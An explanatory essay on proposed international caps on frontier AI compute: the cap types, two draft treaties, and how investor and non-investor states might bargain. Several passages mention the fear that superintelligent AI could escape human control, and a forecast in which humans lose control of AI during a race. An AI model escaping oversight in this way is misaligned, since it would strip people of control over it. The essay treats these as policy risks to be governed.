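# Investor and non-investor states in bargaining over limits on frontier AI compute

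## Compute caps and public stakes in AI computing

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Training adjusts a model's internal parameters using very large amounts of data, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer users' requests. "Frontier AI" is the usual term for the most capable current models, which a handful of companies build, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

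A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the computing power used for frontier AI. Researchers and campaigners have drafted international caps since 2023, mostly because they fear that systems far more capable than today's could escape human control. As of late November 2026, no government has publicly opened negotiations on one. Governments would enter such negotiations with very different stakes, because some have put public money into AI data centres, chips and AI companies, while others have put in little or none. What each would lose under a cap depends on what the cap limits and on the form of any public investment.

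### Why limit compute

An agreement would ideally limit what AI systems can do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, explains in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, when a dangerous system may already exist. However, a developer can estimate the number of training operations before a run starts. These are counted in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. The total tracks a model's cost closely and its capability reasonably well. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes the same case for domestic law, using the FLOP count to identify models that need closer attention.

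Compute depends on physical chips that few companies make. In MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines those chips depend on. They think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as about 10,000 top-end chips, but that detection gets hard below 100 chips.

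FLOP counts are an imperfect measure of capability because better data and better algorithms give a stronger model for the same number of operations. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. On that trend, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years from now would match a run of roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore expects AI to keep improving under a training cap, even one below current practice. Compliance is also a problem to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model among the tools that these proposals need but that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on.

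### What each kind of cap would take from an owner

Suppose a government owns a campus with 100,000 H100-equivalents running and has ordered 400,000 more. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a common measure.)

A **training-run cap** limits the number of operations used to train any one model. All 500,000 chips would stay lawful under it. Both published drafts set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, which the existing campus would reach in under three hours. A run the size of the largest publicly known one would occupy the campus for about two months. The owner could therefore no longer rent the site to a company building a frontier model, but could still run finished models for customers, train small ones and do scientific computing.

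It is uncertain how much business a cap would leave for the owners of AI chips. An analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably held under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, counting both training and inference. More than half of the chips were therefore probably doing other work, which is some reassurance to owners. But the analysis also projected that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute would grow faster than the total during 2026, which would weaken that reassurance. Demand for inference under a cap is also uncertain, and a finance ministry would have to guess at it. Much current construction assumes that models will keep improving. If a cap stopped that, customers might want fewer chips for inference than owners had planned on, or they might want more, because they have barely started to use the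 models they have.

A **stock cap** limits how much AI computing capacity a state, or the world, may have installed. If the limit is set at today's level, the owner can keep the existing 100,000 chips but cannot install the 400,000 on order, and is left with half-finished halls, a power contract and perhaps a penalty to pay the supplier. A lower limit would require some chips to be switched off. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI put the world's stock above 15 million H100-equivalents, drawing over 10 gigawatts. Negotiators would have to divide a total like this between states, which is where arguments over exempting existing compute begin.

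A **growth cap** limits how fast the total may rise. Under a 10 percent annual cap, the owner in the example would need about 17 years to install everything it has ordered. Actual growth is much faster. The peak 8-bit computing capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on Epoch AI's estimates.

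The report's headline figure is larger, 4.6 times, and it refers to the same chips. That one measures how many requests the hardware could serve at once when models work as agents, which depends on memory and on the links between chips as well as on arithmetic. A growth cap therefore needs a unit, and the choice of unit would favour some owners over others. By Epoch AI's model one of Nvidia's GB300 chips has eight times the agent-serving capacity of the older H200, with a much smaller advantage in peak operations. A state with the newest chips would want the treaty to count peak operations. (Epoch AI's figures are calculated potential; in a check with one large model the GB300 delivered about half of what the calculation predicted.)

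A limit on chip production at first caps how fast the world's stock of chips can grow, and later caps how large it can get. If factories may make 3 million H100-equivalents a year and chips last five years, the stock levels off at 15 million, even if buyers order more.

### Two published drafts

The older text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023; cited by other writers as Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil), centers on a Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. States would prohibit the development, possession, transfer and use of AI systems above this threshold, for both civilian and military purposes. Between a Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and the moratorium level, developers and users would have to show that they follow safety rules. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of FLOP count.

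The Miotti–Wasil draft sets no limit on installed chips. Each state would report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware, accept a procedure for verifying that report, and negotiate in good faith on access for independent evaluators. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the thresholds. The treaty's summary foresees lowering them as algorithms improve, so a state that signed at 10²⁴ should expect a lower threshold later. Withdrawal takes six months' notice. The treaty enters into force sixty days after the second ratification, so two countries without a large data centre could bring it into force between themselves without binding any frontier developer. The companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), describes a more plausible sequence, in which the United States and the United Kingdom first cap compute at home and the first country to do so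 then drafts the treaty.

MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, sets its Strict Threshold at the same 10²⁴ FLOP but is much more detailed. It bans training runs above that threshold, and it bans post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically at the site. Existing models may stay in use, however much compute went into them. This is a large difference between the two drafts for an owner of data centres. Read literally, the Miotti–Wasil text would stop a state's data centres from running GPT-4, which its citizens were already using when Miotti published, whereas the MIRI text would let them continue.

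The draft treats chips more strictly. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth in 2025, counts as a covered chip cluster. Within 120 days of entry into force, each state must find all of its covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Owners keep title to their chips. Large data centres can stay where they are and in private hands, while owners of small clusters may have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Owners must give 14 days' notice and get a technical body's approval before moving chips. If that body decides it cannot verify what some chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off, so a monitoring failure could quickly turn a cap on training runs into something close to a cap on the stock of chips. The draft also lets a council limit the world's annual production of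 AI chips, with room for replacing old ones and for modest expansion.

That council has two initial members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body. The two can invite other states to join its deliberations and can admit new members, but no other state has a seat by right. A Gulf government that wanted to train a mid-sized Arabic model in its own building, on its own chips, would need signatures from both the American and Chinese inspectors. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either transfer its covered clusters to council-approved control or make them permanently inoperable. The Miotti–Wasil draft has no comparable provisions.

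The table compares the thresholds with Epoch AI's estimates of real training runs. The last column applies the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for small clusters (8-bit arithmetic, chips busy half the time) to a campus of 100,000 H100s.

| Threshold or model | Training FLOP | Multiple of 10²⁴ | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger Threshold (Miotti) | 10²¹ | 0.001 | 10 seconds |
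| Monitored Threshold (Scher and colleagues) | 10²² | 0.01 | under 2 minutes |
| Post-training limit (Scher and colleagues) | 10²³ | 0.1 | 17 minutes |
| Prohibition in both drafts | 10²⁴ | 1 | 2.8 hours |
| Aramco Metabrain | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11 | 31 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 | 2.5 days |
| Claude Opus 4 (speculative estimate) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 150 | 18 days |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 | 54 days |
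| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 58 days |

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is firmer than its estimate for Claude Opus 4. It based the Grok 3 figure on training time, available hardware and the company's own statements, but inferred the Claude Opus 4 figure from the likely scale of Anthropic's earlier models, with a probable range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the bottom of that range is fifty times the threshold. Saudi Arabia, which is not usually counted among the AI powers, already has a model eleven times the threshold through Aramco, its state-controlled oil company. The Grok 4 figure comes from a separate Epoch AI summary, which in July 2026 still listed it as the largest known run. Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so somebody has probably run a larger one without publishing its size.

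The two drafts count FLOP differently. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Scher and colleagues convert to 16-bit operations or take the raw total, whichever is higher. Developers now do much of their training at 16 or 8 bits, so a treaty conference would have to agree on a conversion rule before a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP had a precise meaning.

Private researchers wrote both drafts, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for theirs does not exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international proposals in April 2026 as "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", but every proposal it names comes from researchers. The talks that governments have held cover smaller matters. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* found little on AI in the Washington summit of 24 September 2026 beyond a channel for flagging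 incidents, and noted that chip export controls were not on the agenda. An opinion piece in the same week, The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*, noted that Trump had rejected calls for international cooperation on AI in his address to the UN General Assembly.

In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported beforehand that American officials wanted to discuss how the two countries could warn each other about safety problems and share tests for advanced systems. It also reported that the emergency notification mechanism from September was not yet working. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, a Hong Kong editorial written after the meeting, described only symbolic pledges. None of these accounts mentions a cap. One could have been discussed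 privately, but a formal negotiation with delegations and a text would be hard to keep out of the press.

### Public stakes by type

A public stake is what a government itself stands to lose from a cap. It covers equity, loans, subsidies, land, power contracts and expected tax revenue. An investor state has a large public stake in AI compute or AI companies. A non-investor state has little or none, though it may still use AI heavily by renting services from abroad.

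The most visible stakes are the shares that state funds hold in AI companies and ventures. Abu Dhabi's MGX, an investment company founded in 2024 with the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI group G42 as partners, was one of four initial equity funders of Stargate, the American data-centre venture that OpenAI announced in January 2025. The Qatar Investment Authority joined the $13 billion funding round that Anthropic announced in September 2025. Neither investment requires chips to be located in the UAE or Qatar. A cap on training runs would still badly hurt a shareholder in a frontier developer, because the share price depends largely on the developer's upcoming models.

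State-owned compute firms expose governments to caps in a different way. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, sell cloud services and develop models. Because the state owns the operating business, a cap on the stock of compute or its growth would directly limit its expansion plans. A cap on training runs would leave most of Humain's sales unaffected, at least if its customers mainly want inference.

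In a hosted campus, the government brings in foreign operators and supplies some mix of site, power, capital and local partner. The clearest case is Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, in which G42 builds a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate inside a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's stake is partly financial, but the country also benefits from being a place where frontier companies do business. A cap on new capacity would leave most of the campus unbuilt.

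Subsidies are usually smaller, and part of the money has already been spent. India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of roughly 10,370 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion, some of which lowers the price of chip time for start-ups and researchers. A cap cannot take back money already spent, but it can take away the industry that the money was meant to produce, which a government may mind much more. Public stakes also include land and power. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy picked four federal sites, Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River, for AI data centres and the power plants to supply them. Land and grid connections keep some value under any cap, since a factory can use the same substation.

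There is no sensible global total for these public stakes. Announcements mix money spent, money pledged, and upper limits that may never be reached. MGX's contribution to Stargate would be counted twice, as Emirati equity and as American data-centre investment. A stake in Anthropic is valued at the price set in the last funding round, and a credible proposal for a compute cap would change that value before anyone signed an agreement.

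The word "investor" also covers very different degrees of commitment. Norway owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft through its oil fund, but it owns shares in thousands of other companies too and could sell them, so few people would call it an AI investor state. Saudi Arabia could not sell a half-built data centre nearly as easily, and it has tied a national development plan to the sector. In the United States, private companies have paid for most data centres, so the government's direct stake is modest relative to the size of the industry. Still, federal land is involved, the government took roughly a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and it expects tax revenue from the whole industry. A state's position in negotiations probably depends on how large its stake is relative to the rest of its wealth and how quickly it could withdraw.

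### Hosts that need a licence

Two states with identical campuses could still differ in whether they can get the chips to fill them. Since 2023 American exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42, and the same number to Humain. A five-gigawatt campus would need many times as many, and each further batch depends on a decision in Washington. The Standard reported in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had also moved to restrict remote access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, which affects whom a foreign host may rent to.

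The UAE is thus already subject to a compute limit that it did not negotiate and that another government can tighten. An owner that controls its supply is in a stronger position because it can refuse a cap and keep building. No state controls the whole supply chain. The United States designs the chips but depends on Taiwan to make them and on a Dutch company for the chipmaking machines. China has a domestic chain that Scher and colleagues call emerging. Still, the United States and China could each keep adding compute for some years over the other's objections, which the UAE could not do if the United States objected.

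A treaty might improve matters for a host that depends on export licences. Under MIRI's draft, sales of AI chips between member states carry a presumption of approval, which is better than waiting on case-by-case licences, although the provision does not oblige Washington to drop its own export controls. States outside the agreement face a presumption of denial. A host with large data centres and no chip industry would find it very hard to stay out, and the withdrawal clause would make leaving nearly as hard.

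## The case that investment decides which side a state takes

A state with no large data centres would lose little under a compute cap, and the cap would restrain the countries whose AI it has most reason to fear. A state that has bought chips, or shares in the companies that use them, would itself bear losses from the cap. This suggests that non-investor states will push for a cap and investor states will resist one. No negotiation has tested this prediction, but political scientists have tested a similar idea on environmental treaties. Those treaties are a reasonable starting point because a pollution limit also requires some countries to give up a profitable activity that puts others at risk.

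### Exposure to harm and the cost of compliance

Political scientists Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994) that a government's position on limiting pollution depends largely on how badly the pollution hurts the country and how much the country would have to spend to comply with a limit. They measure that spending as a share of national income so that large and small countries can be compared. Rating each country high or low on both factors gives four groups. Pushers demand the strictest rules, draggers demand the weakest, and bystanders and intermediates fall in between. Their *National Self-interest* (2002) restated the theory and replied to its critics.

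The table carries the scheme over to a compute cap. Exposure now means exposure to the dangers of uncapped frontier AI.

| | Low exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost of a cap | Bystander: little compute, and leaders who see little danger | Pusher: little compute, and leaders who fear losing control of AI or being dominated by another state's AI |
| High cost of a cap | Dragger: much compute, and leaders who think they can manage the danger | Intermediate: much compute, and the same fears as a pusher |

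Spending on AI differs greatly between states relative to national output. The IndiaAI Mission's whole budget is roughly 0.03 percent of India's annual output. The five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would cost around $250 billion at a common industry estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. That is over two-fifths of the UAE's annual output, although foreign companies would pay for much of the campus.

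A state's exposure depends on which danger its government has in mind. If the danger is a superintelligence that escapes human control, all countries are about equally exposed and differ only in how much they would lose from limits. Investment would then decide a state's position, but it would separate pushers from intermediates, which are reluctant rather than hostile. If the danger is domination by whichever country builds the strongest AI, the leading countries are the least exposed and also have the most compute to lose. The prediction is strongest in this case, because exposure and potential losses both push investors and non-investors apart.

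Some scholars have suggested predicting positions from cost alone, which for a compute cap would mean looking only at investment. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta reject this because it cannot explain why any country would accept an expensive rule. They also concede that governments act on the danger they perceive. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered, although the pollution was not new.

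The theory has a mixed record. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that it largely predicted who supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. On acid rain in Europe, it explained the pushers well, but most other countries were passive. Rowlands applied it to climate change and found that 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. With three possible responses (active support, passivity and resistance), random guessing would have got about 8 right. Kawashima interviewed experts about carbon dioxide policy in five rich countries. In the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, the experts thought that individual political leaders had mattered a great deal and had pushed for cuts whatever the costs. Cost and exposure therefore give a rough first guess, which one determined head of government can overturn.

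The ozone case may also make the theory look more applicable to AI than it is. Chemical companies were developing substitutes for the banned substances, and Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries accepted stricter rules as compliance got cheaper. A frontier developer has no substitute for a very large training run. Better algorithms make a cap easier to accept, but they make it less effective by the same amount.

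Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also noticed that countries hoping to sell pollution-control technology favoured stricter rules. For compute, the nearest equivalent would be selling compliance checks. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's claims about AI, technically capable states between them can mediate and certify. A state that expected to supply the inspectors or the monitoring hardware might support a cap even if it owned a fair amount of compute.

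### Assets that a rule would wipe out

Owners often fight harder than the size of their loss would suggest. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) describes climate policy as a contest between owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields, and owners of assets that warming damages, such as coastal property. It calls politics "existential" when an owner could lose all of something centrally important. An owner facing elimination will try to stop a rule from being made, rather than bargain over its terms as an owner facing lower profits would.

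Saudi Arabia, for example, worked to undermine a United Nations scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider would have been happy to see other countries cut their emissions while it did nothing. But Saudi Arabia sells oil to those countries, so it would lose if any of them cut emissions.

The same distinction matters for AI, and it depends on the kind of stake a state has. A government with chips in its own data centres might welcome a cap that bound everyone else, since it could charge more for its computing time. A government whose sovereign fund owns part of an American developer would lose from an American cap even if it never signed anything. The UAE has a data-centre campus at home and a share in Stargate, so it has some reason both to stay out of a cap and to obstruct one between other countries.

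Whether a cap threatens to eliminate a business or asset depends on its design. A training-run cap would affect only the profits of most data-centre owners, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would end the current business of a company that exists to build ever more capable models. A stock cap that required owners to switch chips off would destroy part of the asset. An investor state that could accept a training-run cap may still oppose it if it expects the limit to tighten, as envisaged in the Miotti–Wasil draft.

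Colgan and colleagues also consider how easily an owner can get out of an investment. Saudi Arabia could hardly leave the oil business without a huge loss, whereas a financial firm can sell one kind of asset and buy another. Norway is relatively friendly to climate policy for an oil producer, partly, they argue, because it turned its oil wealth into a flexible fund. AI chips are somewhere in the middle. An owner can ship and sell them, though a worldwide cap would remove many of the buyers. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within several years, while an oil field can last for decades, so a government about to replace its chips would have less to lose from a limit than one that had just bought them. Data center buildings and power contracts are harder to get out of.

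Colgan and colleagues also assume that more valuable assets give their owners more political power. Policies that favour an industry build up the interests that later defend it, so by their reasoning each year of data-centre construction makes a cap harder to agree. The people who would gain from a rule are usually weaker than those who would lose. Green, one of the same three scholars, argues in the later book *Existential Politics* that owners of clean-energy assets are fewer than owners of fossil assets and have less political weight. A compute cap may have even less support of this kind, because it is hard to name anyone whose property would become much more valuable under one. Translators and outsourcing firms might see their losses slow, but that is a weaker reason to organise.

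### What public money adds

The United States doesn't fit the claim that public investment decides a state's position well. Its direct public stake is modest, yet its president has rejected international cooperation on AI. One explanation, from Colgan and colleagues, is that policymakers are reluctant to harm an important industry, even when its owners don't lobby them, because jobs and growth depend on it. If this is right, the whole economy's exposure to a compute cap predicts a state's position better than the government's own share does, and a ranking by public money alone would put the United States too close to the non-investors.

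Public money probably affects how a government decides. Downie, in *Three Ways to Understand State Actors in International Negotiations*, discusses the political scientist Robert Putnam's view that a negotiator bargains at the same time with foreign governments and with groups at home, including government agencies that can combine to block a deal. A sovereign fund or a ministry that runs a national computing programme already has people involved in the decision, while a private data-centre company has to lobby from outside. A leader who announced the programme would also have to explain its failure.

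Britain's refusal to sign the Helsinki Protocol in the 1980s is a limited precedent. The protocol required a 30 percent cut in sulphur emissions. The Department of the Environment was willing to sign, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. The state owned the power stations that would have had to make most of the cuts, but it isn't clear how much that influenced her decision. The episode therefore shows only that one part of a government can want a treaty while a more powerful part refuses it.

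Public ownership could also make a cap easier to accept. Private owners can go to court or demand compensation when a government makes their property worthless, whereas a government can simply decide to write off a data centre it owns. Colgan and colleagues mention nationalising utilities as a possible way to deal with owners who would otherwise block climate policy. Public money most likely makes a government resist a cap more quickly and steadily, but a government may resist without having invested, or accept a cap even though it has.

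### Investors would share the catastrophe

An investor state has no special protection if AI escapes human control. An investor government that believed in this danger would be an intermediate in the table, and enough fear could bring it into negotiations despite the cost. MIRI's *The Coalition* draws an analogy with wartime alliances. The Western Allies fought alongside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, although Churchill was a lifelong anti-communist. MIRI expects states to put rivalries aside if they come to regard superintelligence as at least as serious a threat as Nazi Germany was.

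The analogy leaves out that the Allies agreed Germany was a threat because it had invaded or attacked them. Governments disagree about whether superintelligence is near, or even possible, and a rich investor state has a motive to believe the reassuring experts. Non-investors may misjudge the danger too. Anton Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers underestimate how far and how fast AI is moving. Governments that see little danger take neither side, even if a cap would cost them little.

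Leicht describes another way middle powers could come to oppose AI progress. He thinks their misjudgements could leave them dependent on America's adversaries and with an incentive to hinder AI development worldwide. Such a state would support a cap because it had missed out on AI's benefits. That motive fits the investment prediction better than fear of extinction does. It may not last, though, since a superpower could remove it by offering a share of the benefits.

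### A coalition without the superpowers

The most developed plan for non-leading states to act on these interests starts from *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, a forecast of how countries would behave if nobody coordinated to prevent dangerous AI. It assumes that once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Eventually the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it can irreversibly impose its will on every other state. In this forecast, governments heavily back the race, which could end in three ways: one superpower wins, humans lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind attacks before it is too late.

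Middle powers have little say in any of this. They cannot win the race, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that they can't match the United States or China across the full range of AI technology. No single middle power can make a superpower stop, either. The forecast calls their remaining option the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes for the best. For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to win, keep control of its AI, avoid a devastating war, and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If a government gave each of these a 70 percent chance and treated them as independent, the wager would succeed less than a quarter of the time. Even then, the ally could do nothing if the superpower later changed its mind.

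Some proposals would make the wager safer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure other countries, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules that govern its models' behaviour. Forethought, a research organisation, has suggested something similar but doubts that it can be made fully binding, because that would require the United States to give up the ability to retrain the AI or switch it off. The wager also looks much less bleak if AI progress levels off. According to the forecast, outcomes are then harder to predict, because AI would no longer decide almost everything.

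"Middle power" and "non-investor state" are different categories. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies deploy their models. The UAE could fit that description, and it has invested heavily. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, says the UAE gave up on full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI, and calls it a valued partner rather than a vassal. An investor like this has already bet on the American industry, on better terms than most, and needs that industry to keep growing for the bet to pay off.

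The same researchers concluded that most middle powers should refuse the wager and combine to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for either superpower. Under the agreement they designed, members would adopt a verification system like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues and press all non-members to join. They would control exports of AI-related hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. If an outsider pursued dangerous research, members would jointly impose penalties agreed in advance, beginning with tighter export controls, followed by targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases the agreement would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would let members claim a right of self-defence.

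The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a government could sign without facing retaliation alone. The researchers hope trade restrictions would then make membership more attractive as the group grew, until each superpower saw joining as a chance to undermine the other.

The European Union and India could together meet the threshold. The EU has roughly 18 percent of world output and between 5 and 6 percent of the world's people, and India has a little over 3 percent of output and nearly 18 percent of the people. But India subsidises computing for its start-ups, and the EU has planned to put public money into very large AI data centres. Most other big economies outside the United States and China have also spent something on compute, so a coalition of only non-investor states would need almost all of them to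 reach 20 percent of world output. The plan therefore needs some investor states to side against their own investments, and under the simple prediction they won't.

The middle powers that could contribute most to a coalition limiting AI compute are also among those with the most to lose by joining. MIRI argues that a partial coalition could work if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Among middle powers, that control lies mainly with Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Their companies earn a great deal from the AI boom, and export controls would cut them off from American customers. Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence against China. All four have this much at stake even though they own only a modest share of the world's AI data centres.

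### Pressing members one by one

When the researchers posted their proposal online, a critic pointed out that the United States could approach coalition members separately and encourage them to defect early, offering one a trade concession and another a security guarantee. It can also use its chip export licences to put pressure on many investor states. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance*, which is about world order in general rather than AI, quotes a speaker who said countries between great powers could either compete with each other for favour or combine. The critic expected countries to compete.

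One of the researchers conceded that the first version of the plan had not dealt with defection, and he suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. He also argued that the coalition ultimately depends on conviction. Governments with superficial reasons for joining could be bought off, but it would be hard to tempt leaders who thought that even the best outcome of superintelligence was a dominant United States dismantling their own state. He is probably right about such leaders, but few governments seem to have them yet, and heavy exit penalties would discourage half-convinced governments from joining. The theory of stable coalitions, which applies to every kind of cap, also bears on whether such a group can hold together.

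The critic also argued that if American or Chinese leaders believed superintelligence was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at lasting dominance. The researcher answered that the agreement includes harsher measures for that reason, and that economic pressure might at least slow the superpowers while middle powers built up a military deterrent. This plan would be hard on countries that depend on American or Chinese trade. Another commenter thought many of them would rather spend the money on their own weapons, especially if they feared more for their sovereignty than for human survival, because joining a coalition with security commitments also means giving up some sovereignty.

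Joining has a more ordinary drawback, which would be felt as soon as the agreement took effect. Members would have to restrict AI services from outside, and the leading services come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese companies. Banks, hospitals and software firms in a country with no data centres of its own could lose tools they use every day. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, that is a high cost of compliance, and it falls on the same states that should be pushers according to the investment prediction.

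## The case that states without compute want access, not limits

Many poorer governments complain that they have too little AI, and a treaty that cut off foreign AI services would leave them with even less. A state with no data centres might therefore oppose or ignore a cap, even though it has no hardware to lose. It might think a cap would shut it out for good, or it might be planning data centres of its own. It might also depend on a supplier that opposes limits, and find it safer to agree with the supplier.

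Few countries have AI compute that customers can rent from a cloud company. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, in a count cited by Deloitte, found it in 34 countries, of which 24 had compute good enough for training. An earlier paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), sorted countries by the chips that the largest cloud companies had installed there. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to developing models, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished ones, and "Compute Desert" countries host none. Counts of cloud compute leave out private clusters and national supercomputers, so some governments have more compute than these counts suggest.

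In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, and Vilas Dhar, the head of an American foundation, compare two engineers working on the same crop forecasts for West Africa. The one in London can test a new version every half hour, while the one in Lagos may wait days.

Governments have asked for more AI resources. African states meeting in Kigali in April 2025 endorsed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion AI fund for the continent. In September 2026 the leaders of BRICS, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa and Ethiopia, met in New Delhi. ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026) reported that their declaration called for cooperation on access to AI resources and for safe and reliable systems. The declaration contained no limits on frontier development, although several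 heads of American AI companies were calling for a slower pace around that time. BRICS also includes China and the UAE, which have a great deal of compute, so the declaration does not represent only non-investors.

### Exclusion and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons, while every other member promises never to acquire any. In return, the five agreed to share civil nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Non-nuclear members have complained ever since that the five kept the weapons and neglected the negotiations. China qualified as one of the five because it had tested in 1964. India, which first tested in 1974, never joined, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

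A latecomer could make the same complaint about a compute cap, and more fairly about some designs than others. The draft by Scher and colleagues exempts existing models, so American and Chinese companies could keep selling models trained with hundreds of times the compute it allows, while nobody else could ever train one. The Miotti–Wasil draft is easier to defend on this point because it has no such exemption. It resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required states that had chemical weapons to destroy them.

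According to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), India's government has consistently argued that AI governance must not become a way to freeze the gap in capabilities. In CNA's *‘Neither feasible nor desirable’*, Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India says that the countries and companies with the most powerful models have largely shaped the debate over slowing down AI. She thinks much of the Global South cares more about using AI in farming, schools and public services.

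A state can make this complaint and still support limits. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, MK (2026) insists that a pause must not preserve the American and Chinese lead, but he wants India to propose one. The pause would be temporary and verifiable, with independent evaluators inside the frontier companies and agreed capability levels that trigger more testing or a halt. He objects to the terms on which the leaders might stop, and India could negotiate those terms.

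The history of the nuclear treaty supports the same conclusion. Nearly every state joined, because most feared a neighbour's bomb more than they resented the five states allowed to keep theirs. Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never been members, and the first three all built weapons. Many states resented the unequal rules, but those that refused to join were mainly states that wanted nuclear weapons for themselves. A compute cap might provoke more refusals. Members of the nuclear treaty could still have nuclear power, but frontier models serve hospitals and exporters as well as armies, so a state that gave up building one would also give up civilian uses.

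### Plans that a cap would cut short

A government's future stake is the value it places on compute that it hopes to have, as in India. According to Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, the IndiaAI Mission supports 20 projects to build Indian models, and by July 2026 it had allotted 9.3 million hours of chip time. If the chips averaged 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a realistic rate for an H100 working in 8-bit arithmetic, all those hours would yield about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of the compute that went into Grok 4. But one of the companies involved, Sarvam AI, plans a model with a trillion parameters. An opinion piece in The Indian Express, *India is facing a tech crisis. But it can still catch up*, proposes going further by requiring every data centre in India to reserve perhaps a quarter of its capacity for a national pool, partly so that India could train a frontier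 model.

Some Indians see a slowdown elsewhere as an opportunity. Kumari suggests that India could use slower frontier development to expand its computing power and close other gaps. On this view, India should welcome a cap that binds only the leaders and oppose one that also binds India. The leaders would be unlikely to offer a cap that binds only them for long.

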